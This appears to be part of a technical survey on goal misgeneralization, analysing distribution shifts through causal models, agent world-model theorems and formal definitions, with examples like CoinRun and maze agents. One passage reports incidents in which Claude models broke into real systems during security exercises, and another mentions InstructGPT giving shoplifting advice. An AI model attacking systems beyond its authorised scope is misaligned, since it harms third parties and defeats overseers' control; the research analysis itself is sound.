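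If X is the whole prompt, this is a covariate shift, because the mark does not affect the correct answer. Whether questions marked B lie within the training support depends on which stages count as training. The reinforcement learning stage included none of them, but the imitation stage included some, and half of its example responses to them were refusals. The training signal was therefore correct only in the later stage. The same question arises for any model trained in several stages. Brown and Young found that their maze agents kept preferences from a first stage after a second stage with a different target, so the most recent training distribution may not fully explain an agent's behavior.

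*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related possibility without an experiment. An agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels that are always right. It could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These policies differ only on code the engineer would misjudge. Both are optimal in training, so the training data must contain no such code, and the cases that distinguish the policies are outside its support by construction.

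### The cases side by side

The table gives the category of each experimental case with everything the agent observes as X.

| Case | What changed | What stayed fixed | Support in training | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Position of the cheese | Reward rule, effects of actions | None for other positions | Covariate shift |
| Yellow gem or red line | Both objects | Effects of actions | None | Undetermined |
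| Keys and Chests | Ratio of keys to chests | Reward rule, effects of actions | None | Covariate shift |
| Monster Gridworld | Episode length, and so how often monsters are absent | Starting layouts, reward rule | Little or none | Mainly covariate shift, over states |
| Tree Gridworld | Number of trees, through the agent's chopping | Reward rule, regrowth rule | Little at first | Covariate shift, relative to past experience |
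| Anti-expert | Order in which the partner visits the spheres | Reward rule | Yes until the first penalty, then none | Concept shift, then covariate shift |
| "What's 6?" | Number of unknowns | Written instruction | None in the examples | Covariate shift |
| Answer always A | Position of the correct option | Kind of problem, reward rule | None for B, C or D | Covariate shift; partly label shift |
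| Questions marked A or B | The mark | Questions and answers | None in reinforcement learning | Covariate shift |

The lack of support in most rows may partly reflect how researchers choose their demonstrations. The easiest way to produce goal misgeneralization is to use a proxy that works perfectly in training, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display the failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the agent that ignores the coin as its illustration. The table is therefore poor evidence about which shifts would cause goal misgeneralization in ordinary use. But Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a major war, never vary during training, so missing support is not limited to laboratory examples.

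They also suggest reading some well-known errors of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization. One system was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another was more likely to diagnose pneumonia in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Such proxies need not predict the label perfectly in training, so the training data may well include rulers beside harmless lesions, much as 1% of the junction's training levels have the coin on the left. The X-ray system could also face a label shift if it moved to a hospital where pneumonia was less common.

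### When the training signal or the setting is uncertain

Sometimes we can't classify a case because we don't know what the training signal rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that the proxy goal "be informative" worked well in training because few of the requests there were harmful. But the people who rated the model's answers had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and may have preferred answers like this one. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were inconsistent. If the ratings favoured harmful answers, the training signal was wrong and the case is not goal misgeneralization.

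A different uncertainty arises in the four incidents covered by Anthropic (2026), *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and found no goals beyond the assigned task. The incidents are relevant here only because the setting changed from simulated to real while the instructions stayed the same.

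If X is the instructions alone, this is a concept shift, because the correct response to the same text is to attack when the target is part of an exercise and to hold back when it belongs to a stranger. If X also includes all the evidence that a model gathers, the change is closer to a covariate shift, because the model should hold back in any setting when there are clear signs of a real system. Much of that evidence was available. Anthropic took the outputs that one model, Claude Mythos 5, had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly acknowledged signs of a real system in only about 1% of its actions.

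Covariate shift describes these cases only to the extent that the evidence distinguishes a simulation from a real setting. Another model found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public storage site was missing, which suggested a simulation. Where the same observations could come from either setting, some concept shift remains. Anthropic suggests that models may lean toward assuming a simulation when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulated. Whether the setting is simulated is a hidden variable, and this guess about it would be reasonable in training but poor after the configuration error.

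## What does a causal description of the shift add?

At the junction, the same change in the levels counted as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on which variables we put into X. A causal description identifies the step that changed in the process that generates the levels.

### Mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model is a list of variables with a rule for producing each one. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, write the rule for a variable X_i as

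X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i)

Here pa_i stands for the direct causes of X_i, and U_i is random noise, independent of the noise in the other variables. The sign ":=" means that changing a cause changes its effect but not the reverse. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The rule for a variable, including the noise, is its mechanism, and P(X_i | pa_i) describes the mechanism in terms of probability.

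Take the junction with the door on a random side, and suppose that the program that builds the levels places the door first and the coin second. The graph is door → coin → correct turn, and there are three mechanisms:

- The door is on the left or the right with equal probability.
- The coin is on the door's side with probability 0.99 in training and 0.5 in deployment.
- The correct turn is toward the coin.

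The joint distribution is the product of the three:

P(door, coin, turn) = P(door) × P(coin | door) × P(turn | coin)

Only the middle factor differs between training and deployment. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) define shifts this way, by replacing one conditional distribution and holding the rest fixed. In their example, doctors change how they order tests while the patients stay the same. Covariate shift is the special case in which the replaced factor is the distribution of all the inputs.

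Someone who monitored the door, the coin and the correct turn one at a time would not notice the change at the junction, because each is on the right half of the time in both distributions.

An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, written do(coin = left), and so removes the arrows into it. A soft intervention replaces the variable's mechanism without fixing its value. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives knocking out a gene as an example of a hard intervention and silencing one as an example of a soft intervention.

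Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. In 99% of the training levels where the coin is on the left, the door is also on the left. If someone moves the coin to the left in every level after the program has placed the door, the door is on the left in only half of them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with storks. The number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not produce more babies.

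Schölkopf and colleagues model distribution shifts as interventions, which need not be deliberate. Their "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis is that a shift usually changes only a few mechanisms. The junction is an extreme case, since only one of its three mechanisms changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, likewise treat shifts as soft interventions.

### Five kinds of drift

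Barboza and colleagues sort shifts, which they call drift, by which part of the causal model changes. Their "target" is the variable to be predicted, here the correct turn. The junction examples in the table are ours.

| Type | What changes | Example at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous drift | The distribution of a variable with no causes in the graph | The door is on the right in 80% of levels |
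| Endogenous drift | The mechanism of a variable that has causes in the graph | The coin is on the door's side in 60% of levels instead of 99% |
| Confounder drift | A common cause that links an input to the target | A hidden plan sets both the door's side and the coin's, and some plans become more common |
| Target drift | The mechanism of the target | Someone swaps the controls, so the correct command is reversed |
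| Structural drift | The arrows in the graph | The coin's side stops depending on the door |

The shift at the junction is, strictly, structural drift, because in deployment a fair flip decides the coin's side and the arrow from the door to the coin disappears. If the coin were on the door's side in 51% of deployment levels, the arrow would remain and the shift would be endogenous drift, though this would make almost no difference to the agent. Definitions of soft intervention also differ on whether direct causes can change. Barboza and colleagues require a soft intervention to keep the same direct causes, whereas *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) allows the new mechanism to have different ones.

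To test the taxonomy, Barboza and colleagues generated artificial data streams of 20,000 examples from three causal graphs and made a change every 2,000 examples. They tracked the accuracy of a decision-tree classifier that kept learning throughout. Target drift usually lowered accuracy without changing the distribution of inputs, while exogenous drift changed the inputs and had a low to moderate effect on accuracy.

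Exogenous drift also raised Barboza and colleagues' measure of change in P(Y|X), even though every cause-and-effect relation was intact. That measure compares simple models fitted before and after the change, so part of the rise may come from how well those models fit. In one graph, where the inputs included effects of the target, target drift had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when the arrow from the target to one of those effects disappeared. They conclude that the classifier had used the effects as a shortcut and had not learned what produces the target.

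### Why one event looked like two shifts

Barboza and colleagues prove a result that applies directly to the junction. If the mechanism of one variable changes while all the others, including the target's, stay the same, then P(target | all its direct causes) stays the same, but P(target | an earlier cause) may change.

The first half follows almost at once, because P(target | all its direct causes) is the target's mechanism, which by assumption has not changed. For the second half, we average over the variable in between:

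P(turn right | door right) = Σ P(turn right | coin) × P(coin | door right)

The sum runs over the two possible sides of the coin. In training it is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 0.99, and in deployment it is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. P(turn right | coin right) is 1 in both.

The result also holds when the arrow from the door to the coin disappears, because the target's mechanism is still intact. The shift therefore preserves the relation used by a policy that follows the coin, but not the one used by a policy that follows the door. If X is the full view, it includes the coin, which directly causes the correct turn, so P(Y|X) is stable and the event looks like covariate shift. If X is only the door, the changed mechanism lies between X and the correct turn, so P(Y|X) changes and the same event looks like concept shift.

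Describing the shift causally removes one difficulty with the door-only reading, which required us to look at the agent before we could name the shift. Whether the agent follows the coin or the door, the causal description is that the coin's mechanism changed. The two policies differ in which variable they depend on.

The causal description also shows that the two sets of categories don't match one to one. Barboza and colleagues list both endogenous drift and target drift under changes in P(Y|X). At the junction, endogenous drift changes P(Y|X) only if X leaves out the coin. More generally, if X contains every direct cause of the target and none of its effects, endogenous drift elsewhere in the graph cannot change P(Y|X).

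The causal description also helps with cases outside the training support, where P(Y|X) has no determinate value. The rule "turn toward the coin" covers every arrangement, including those that never occurred. We can therefore say the target's mechanism stayed the same, but only because the designers know the reward rule.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria point out a related limit on evaluation. We can use existing data to study events becoming more or less common, but not situations the data never contain.

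### Stable predictors

The idea of relying only on relations that stay the same under a shift predates this taxonomy. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, start from a causal graph and add a marker to each mechanism that may differ between environments. They call a predictor stable if its predictions are independent of the markers.

Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, and neither effect varies between hospitals. Smoking, which the records omit, makes cancer more likely and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but prescribing habits vary between hospitals. An ordinary predictor that uses either chest pain or aspirin use is unstable because the local prescribing policy affects both. So giving a predictor more variables can make it less stable,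 unless they include the right ones.

In *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions and the Tradeoff Between Stability and Performance*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) mark individual arrows as unstable. By their test, P(Y|Z) is stable if the mechanism of Y is stable and no path that carries statistical dependence from Z to Y contains an unstable arrow. At the junction, the unstable arrow runs from the door to the coin. The only path from the door to the correct turn includes that arrow, while the path from the coin to the correct turn does not.

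They apply this to a well-known model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. In the training data, patients with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, before any patient had received such care, so it would have wrongly treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthma corresponds to the door and intensive care to the coin. If the data had recorded who went to intensive care, a predictor that used this information could have been stable.

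Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria show that stable models guard against the worst environment, but unstable ones can do better on average. If a wall hid the coin at the junction, the only stable option would be to ignore the door and guess, which gives an error of 50% in every environment. A predictor that follows the door does far better than that in training and no worse in deployment. It would do worse only in an environment where the coin was usually on the side away from the door.

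### Predicting effects and predicting causes

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, from cause to effect, from anticausal prediction, from effect to cause. Reading a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The paper assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, covariate shift is paired with causal prediction and label shift with anticausal prediction, as in Moreno-Torres and colleagues.

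Choosing a turn from the coin's position is causal prediction. An agent that works from pixels, as in CoinRun, also has an anticausal task, because it must infer the coin's position from an image that the position helped to produce. A shift in where coins appear does not change how the image is rendered, so the agent has no new mechanism to learn for either step.

A constant mechanism doesn't guarantee that a learned rule will keep working. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues warn that learning from finite data may favour a simple rule that fits well where training inputs are common and badly where deployment inputs are common. "Move right" in CoinRun is such a rule. Their warning concerns prediction in general, but it describes how a model can learn a proxy instead of the intended goal even when P(Y|X) never changes.

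### What the graph leaves open

All of this depends on having the right graph, which the data may not determine. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2019), in *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, note that three different graphs can connect three variables in a chain and imply the same independence relations. We assumed that the program places the door first. It could instead place the coin first and then put the door on the coin's side in 99% of levels, or pick one of four plans that each set the sides of both the door and the coin.

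All three programs can produce the same training levels and the same deployment levels. But between training and deployment, the first program changes how it places the coin, the second changes how it places the door, and the third changes how it chooses a plan. Someone can tell the programs apart by intervening on them. If they fix the door on the right in the training version before the program places anything else, the coin will be on the right in 99% of levels under the first program but only 50% under the other two. Fixing the coin in the same way distinguishes the second program from the third.

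This uncertainty doesn't affect the diagnosis of the door-follower, because under every one of these programs the coin has a stable relation to the correct turn and the door does not. It would matter to someone who wanted to restore the old levels, because they would have to know which part of the program to repair.

Even when the causal graph is known, the shifted distribution may not identify the intervention that produced it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, show that two different interventions on a fair coin flip can produce the same biased flip. Likewise, in the junction with a fixed door, a designer could get an even split between left and right either by choosing the side of each level's coin at random with equal odds, or by moving 49 of every 99 right-hand coins to the left and leaving the others alone.

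In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the harm that a wrong guess about the mechanism can do. Their model predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, or because a software fault leaves some users unmatched to their records and fills in zeros. In the second case, P(Y|X) appears to change, although the relation between real activity and cancelling stays the same.

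They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without new labels. When people really listened less, reweighting old data on the assumption of covariate shift gave an average error of 0.01, while a method that assumed a recording fault gave 0.41. When the recording fault was the cause, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. Assuming that the score had not changed gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09 in the two situations, so each method was less accurate than assuming no change when it assumed the wrong mechanism.

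Finding the right mechanism from observations alone requires further assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes, which Barboza and colleagues say seldom hold in practice. Butler and colleagues say that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, though they think even a rough graph can help. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues observe that most work on causality takes the variables as given. When the input is pixels, somebody first has to decide that "coin" and "door" are the variables that matter.

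Even a correct and complete graph of the junction would describe only the environment. It would include the correct turn but not the agent's. We can add the agent's turn as a fourth variable, with an arrow from the coin for the coin-follower and from the door for the door-follower. But the door-avoider has the same arrow as the door-follower, and its error decreases under the same shift.

An arrow from the door also doesn't show what the agent is after. An agent that wants the coin but can't see it would go to the door too, because the door is the best available clue, and its mechanism would be the same as that of an agent that wants the door. Causal influence diagrams, which Ceriscioli and Mohan use for planning, add separate nodes for decisions and for the utility those decisions serve.

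## How can an agent be competent and still pursue the wrong goal?

An agent's knowledge of its environment is separate from the goal it pursues, and causal influence diagrams represent the two separately. Richens and Everitt use these diagrams to prove that an agent that copes well with many changes to its environment must have learned how that environment works. Their proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it applies equally to proxy goals and intended ones.

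### Adding the agent to the graph

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the usual conventions. Circles are chance nodes, which describe the environment, squares are decision nodes, which the agent controls, and diamonds are utility nodes, whose expected sum the agent tries to maximise. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start before it acts. The mechanism of a decision node is the agent's policy, which the diagram does not specify.

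In the diagram for the junction where the door is on a random side, the door's side and the coin's side are chance nodes, the turn is the decision node and the reward is the utility node. An arrow runs from the door to the coin, as before. Arrows also run from the coin and the turn to the utility, which is 1 if the turn matches the coin's side and 0 otherwise. If the agent sees everything, arrows also run from the door and the coin to the turn.

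We can describe an agent that wants to reach the door by moving one arrow, so that the utility depends on the door's side instead of the coin's. The chance nodes, their mechanisms and the agent's view stay the same.

Richens and Everitt distinguish shifts in the environment, which change the mechanisms of chance nodes, from shifts in the task, which change the utility. The fall from 99% to 50% at the junction is an environment shift. A task shift would occur if the designers started to reward the agent for reaching the door. Goal misgeneralization occurs under an environment shift, but in deployment the door-follower behaves as a good agent would after that task shift.

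### What an adaptable agent has to know

Richens and Everitt treat an agent as a function that takes a description of an environment shift and returns a policy for it. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and has to make good decisions there without experimenting first. They measure the agent's regret against the best policy that uses the same observations.

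The agent must have low regret under a large set of shifts called local interventions. Each one changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as "move the coin to the left" or "swap the coin's side". The set also includes random mixtures of these rules. Local interventions are possible in any causal graph. By contrast, "put the door on the coin's side" makes the door depend on the coin, which would create a loop if the door already influenced the coin.

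Their first theorem shows that if an agent acts optimally under every such shift, its policies determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect its utility. The second theorem allows some regret, in which case the policies determine an approximate model. This model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, the third theorem shows that anyone with a good enough causal model can work out low-regret policies for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the variables in the model.

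We can infer a probability from an agent's choices at the junction, using their method with our own numbers. Suppose a wall hides the coin, so the agent sees only the door, which we fix on the right in every level. In a share q of the levels, the program places the coin as it did in training, and in the rest we put it on the left. The coin is therefore on the right with probability 0.99 × q. An optimal agent turns left when q is small and switches to the right when this probability passes one half, at q ≈ 0.505. Someone who did not know the 0.99 could find the switching point by trying different values of q, and then calculate 0.5 / 0.505 ≈ 0.99.

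The same test shows which way the arrow points. If the program placed the coin first, the coin would be on the right with probability 0.5 × q, and the agent would never have a reason to prefer the right. An agent that adapts well to both programs must therefore treat them differently, even if the programs produce identical training levels.

We can infer less from an imperfect agent. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, it may switch anywhere between q ≈ 0.45 and q ≈ 0.56, so the inferred probability could be anywhere between 0.90 and 1. If its regret can be at most 0.02, the inferred probability is between 0.97 and 1.

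### Which way the arrow points

The theorems also matter for the shift categories. In the clinic described earlier, half of all patients are infected, and 90% of infected and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. Suppose everyone at a new clinic has taken a drug that causes fever. Because infection causes fever and not the reverse, fever no longer indicates infection, and a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of being infected. If fever caused infection, the drug would instead raise everyone's chance to 90%. The original data fit both causal directions equally well.

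Richens and Everitt conclude that a learner can adapt to both covariate shift and label shift only if it can tell from its training data whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Labelled data from a single distribution aren't enough to determine this without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from deployment can help in principle. For example, if a known change in the infection rate also changes the number of patients with a fever, infection must be a cause of fever.

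They use "covariate shift" in a nonstandard way, for any intervention on the features, even when the labels cause the features. At the clinic with the drug, P(infected | fever) falls from 90% to 50%, so this is a concept shift by the standard definition.

### How far the theorems reach

The first two theorems hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the variance of the utility but never its mean. Richens and Everitt also assume that the chance nodes include every common cause and that the utility function is known.

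Another assumption is that no single policy is optimal under every shift. The junction with the full view violates this assumption, because turning toward the coin is best wherever the coin is. An agent that follows the coin there has zero regret even if it knows nothing about how the door and the coin are related, which is why the calculation above needed a wall.

The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any part of the environment that matters to its utility. The junction satisfies this because turning left or right doesn't move the coin. In a maze, however, every step changes the agent's position, so the original theorems don't cover CoinRun or the cheese mazes. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion still holds when actions affect the environment,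 and apply the result to tasks with many steps.

*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop version of this work by Ceriscioli and Mohan, gives the example of an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler. Their algorithm must be given the variables that the agent's decision directly affects, and with what probabilities, but it can reconstruct the rest of the environment from the agent's policies.

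Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred. They defend this assumption, which may seem unrealistic, by arguing that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that must detect the shift itself needs at least the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own experience, and looks for the corresponding knowledge in their memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) weakens the conditions in other ways, requiring low regret only on average and allowing random policies and incomplete observations.

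The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the phrase "world model". The theorems show that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent about different shifts. They don't show that the agent contains such a model as a separate part, or consults one when it acts. The argument about proxy goals depends only on the first result, which concerns the agent's behaviour.

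### The same knowledge with a different utility

The theorems fix a utility in advance, but it need not be the one the designers intended. We infer that if that utility is the proxy, an agent with low regret for it under many shifts must know how the variables that affect it work, but need not know anything about variables that affect only the intended goal.

At the junction, the program places the door first, so the coin has no effect on whether the agent reaches the door. An agent can therefore have zero regret for the door under every shift without having learned anything about coins. But if a wall hides the coin, an agent can find coins under many shifts only if it has learned how the door is placed and how the door's side affects the coin's side. By the third theorem, that knowledge would be enough to reach doors as well.

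This depends on the order in which the program places the coin and the door. If it placed the coin first, the coin's position would affect the door's, and an agent that sought the door but could not see it would have to learn about coins. So an agent's good knowledge of what causes the intended goal is no evidence that it pursues that goal.

Ceriscioli and Mohan's multi-agent results give this some support. They show that a single robust agent's policies can be enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the other agents in the same environment, even though those agents may have different utilities. At a junction that met the conditions for these results, someone could use a coin-seeker's choices to build a door-seeker.

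Pursuing many goals requires less of an agent than coping with many environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers agents that achieve a wide range of goals in one fixed environment. These agents must also have learned how their environment changes over time, but they don't need to know the causal relations between variables at the same moment. For instance, such an agent wouldn't need to know whether the door's side determines the coin's side or the reverse.

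*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a closely related result about trained agents. It assumes that the intended utility and the proxy have the same optimal policies in every training environment, but that in some other environment every policy that is optimal for the proxy is very poor for the intended goal. An agent may be capable of pursuing the proxy in all these environments and have a model of the world that is correct except for the utility. Its policies in training are then also optimal for the intended goal, so a training process that can produce any capable, optimal agent can produce this one, which will fail in the other environment.

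The proof shows that this failure is possible, but not that it is likely. It applies to the junction only if the coin is on the same side as the door in every training level. If they are on different sides in 1% of levels, an agent that follows the door is not quite optimal, and sufficiently thorough training would rule it out.

Uncertainty about the environment would not correct the goal either. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a planning agent that assigns a probability to each possible shift and updates these probabilities with every observation, but its reward function stays fixed. If that reward were the proxy, the agent could work out that the coin's mechanism had changed and still go to the door.

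### Two formal definitions

So far we have assumed that an agent pursues the door. The formal definitions of goal misgeneralization need a criterion for when an actual policy counts as pursuing something.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of where the agent went and what it did. One explanation is that an "agent" with some reward function R produced it. The other is that a "device" d did, meaning a rule that reacts to observations without having been optimised for anything. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by prior probabilities η:

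p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over devices d

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test environment and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over its trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal the agent might be pursuing.

They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using scripted movements instead of a trained network. The capability failure imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. It moves at random for 50 steps, but if it crosses that route, it follows it to the end. The middle columns give negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

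| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the usual place (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps unless it meets the memorised route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to the new place (robust) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

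The comparison distinguishes capability failure from goal misgeneralization and robust behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other, so the definition also requires low reward. The test was also fairly easy, because the devices could react only to the kind of cell in front of them, and such a rule rarely produces a direct path to a particular square.

Shah and colleagues avoid priors and define goals through tasks. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well without further tuning. A model is capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well is quick compared with learning the task from scratch. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not the intended one. The model does not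 need to represent a goal internally.

Their simplest example is an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights for these are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. In two past choices, she took a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. The weights 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, although they favour higher costs and night flights. An assistant that happens to learn these weights books the worst available flight in the test. Anyone could correct it by changing the weights, so it has the capability that the definition requires.

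### A door-follower that cannot perceive coins

As we saw earlier, the definitions give different results for a door-follower when a wall hides the coin. They are also hard to apply when the coin is in full view but the agent's network has never learned to recognise coins.

Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, the door-follower's reward is low, so whether its behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization depends on whether an agent or a device explains it better. Since the door-follower perceives only the door, there are four simple devices: always turn left, always turn right, turn toward the door, and turn away from it. If all four are equally likely beforehand, and the door has been on both sides, only turning toward the door fits, so the behaviour has a probability of 1/4 under the device explanation. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have the coin or the door as its goal,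 and would go straight to it. Once the coin and the door have been apart, only the door fits, so the behaviour has a probability of 1/2 under the agent explanation.

The door-follower therefore counts as an agent, but only because our list has fewer goals than devices. If we added six more goals that predicted different behaviour, the agent explanation would fall to 1/8 and the same policy would count as a device. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation becomes intractable in large environments.

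Shah and colleagues would count the agent as capable of reaching coins if quick tuning would let it do so. They note that the flight assistant could not learn to choose the flight with the fewest daytime flights, because it lacks a feature it would need. By that reasoning, an agent that follows doors and cannot represent coins is not capable of the intended goal, so its failure is a capability failure. The case is less clear for a neural network than for a model with three weights. If the network's existing visual features let it learn about coins from a few examples, it counts as capable. The definition sets no threshold for "quickly", and Shah and colleagues call it provisional.

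The same doubt applies to CoinRun. When Shah and colleagues repeated that experiment, the agent earned almost the same reward with the coin made invisible, so it apparently made little or no use of the coin. Agents trained with more varied coin positions succeeded, which shows what the network can learn from scratch, but not how quickly someone could tune the agent that failed.

The extra requirement helps in choosing a remedy, because an agent that can't represent coins needs new capabilities as well as a new goal. It helps less in judging the danger, because an agent that heads for the door reaches it just as reliably whether or not it could learn to recognise coins.

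### Two proxies in one system

Both definitions attribute a goal to a policy as a whole, but the parts of a trained system can reflect different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training.

To find out what the critic had learned, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also calculated which pixels most influenced the estimates, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The critic therefore appeared to assign high value to the end wall.

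They then made the end wall permeable. An actor that followed the critic's estimates would stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through.

The actor's proxy was therefore "move right" and the critic's was closer to "move to the wall", and neither matched the goal of reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two components have different biases, so an actor might pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value of each state. We can still draw a single utility node for the agent's behaviour, but there may not be any part of the network that contains that utility.

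### Can we tell the two failures apart?

Goal failures and capability failures can be hard to separate in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that associates rulers with malignant skin lesions. We could say the classifier has the wrong goal of detecting rulers, but it also becomes bad at predicting malignancy, which looks like an ordinary loss of capability. Hadshar also cites an interview in which Victoria Krakovna, who helped write Shah and colleagues' definition, agreed that the two failures can be hard to distinguish.

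Hadshar adds that a system with a badly wrong goal is unlikely to be deployed if its capabilities fail too. That is reassuring only if its developers test it in situations where the failure appears. In tests on levels like those in training, the door-follower would be correct 99% of the time.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a different overlap, in agents that propose targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target takes some capability, because the agent has to predict whether and how it would get there. Better judgement reduces both kinds of failure, since the agent reaches its targets more reliably and is less likely to choose bad ones.

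The main reply is that a better world model can reduce capability failures while making goal failures worse, as Ngo and colleagues point out. Their example of an agent with separate world and reward models is PlaNet, which learns one model to represent the current state, another to predict the effects of actions and a third to predict rewards. It generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates the total reward. In such a system, researchers could in principle replace the model that predicts effects without changing the reward model, which they could not do with the CoinRun actor because it has no separate reward model.

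Researchers can measure an agent's performance on the true goal and the proxy goal separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by scoring their maze agents for reaching the corner, the proxy goal, as well as for the true goal. They tested the agents on 256 levels that distinguished the two goals, and checked that the agents performed well on 256 levels that did not. Agents that did badly on the true goal tended to do well on the proxy, so incompetence could not explain their low reward.

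We could test the ruler classifier in the same way, by measuring how accurately it detects rulers. The test works only if someone has already guessed the proxy, and the proxy has to be a non-trivial task, because any policy is competent at doing whatever it does. The test also doesn't establish Shah and colleagues' extra condition. A high score on the proxy shows that the agent can reach the corner of a maze, but we would have to tune it further to see whether it could quickly learn to find the cheese.

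## What do bounds on prediction error say about such an agent?

Learning theory provides upper bounds on how much a model's error can rise when the data change, and these bounds don't require guessing an agent's proxy goal. At the junction, the best-known bound exactly matches the door-follower's error, but it is almost as high for the coin-follower. It also counts wrong actions, which can be a poor guide to what an agent achieves.

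### The bound and its proof

The bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider tasks with two possible outputs, such as "left" and "right". A hypothesis is a rule that assigns one of the outputs to every input, so each non-random policy at the junction is a hypothesis. H is the set of hypotheses that the learner can choose from. For every hypothesis h in H,

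E_dep(h) ≤ E_train(h) + ½d + λ

E_train(h) and E_dep(h) are the error rates of h under the training and deployment distributions.

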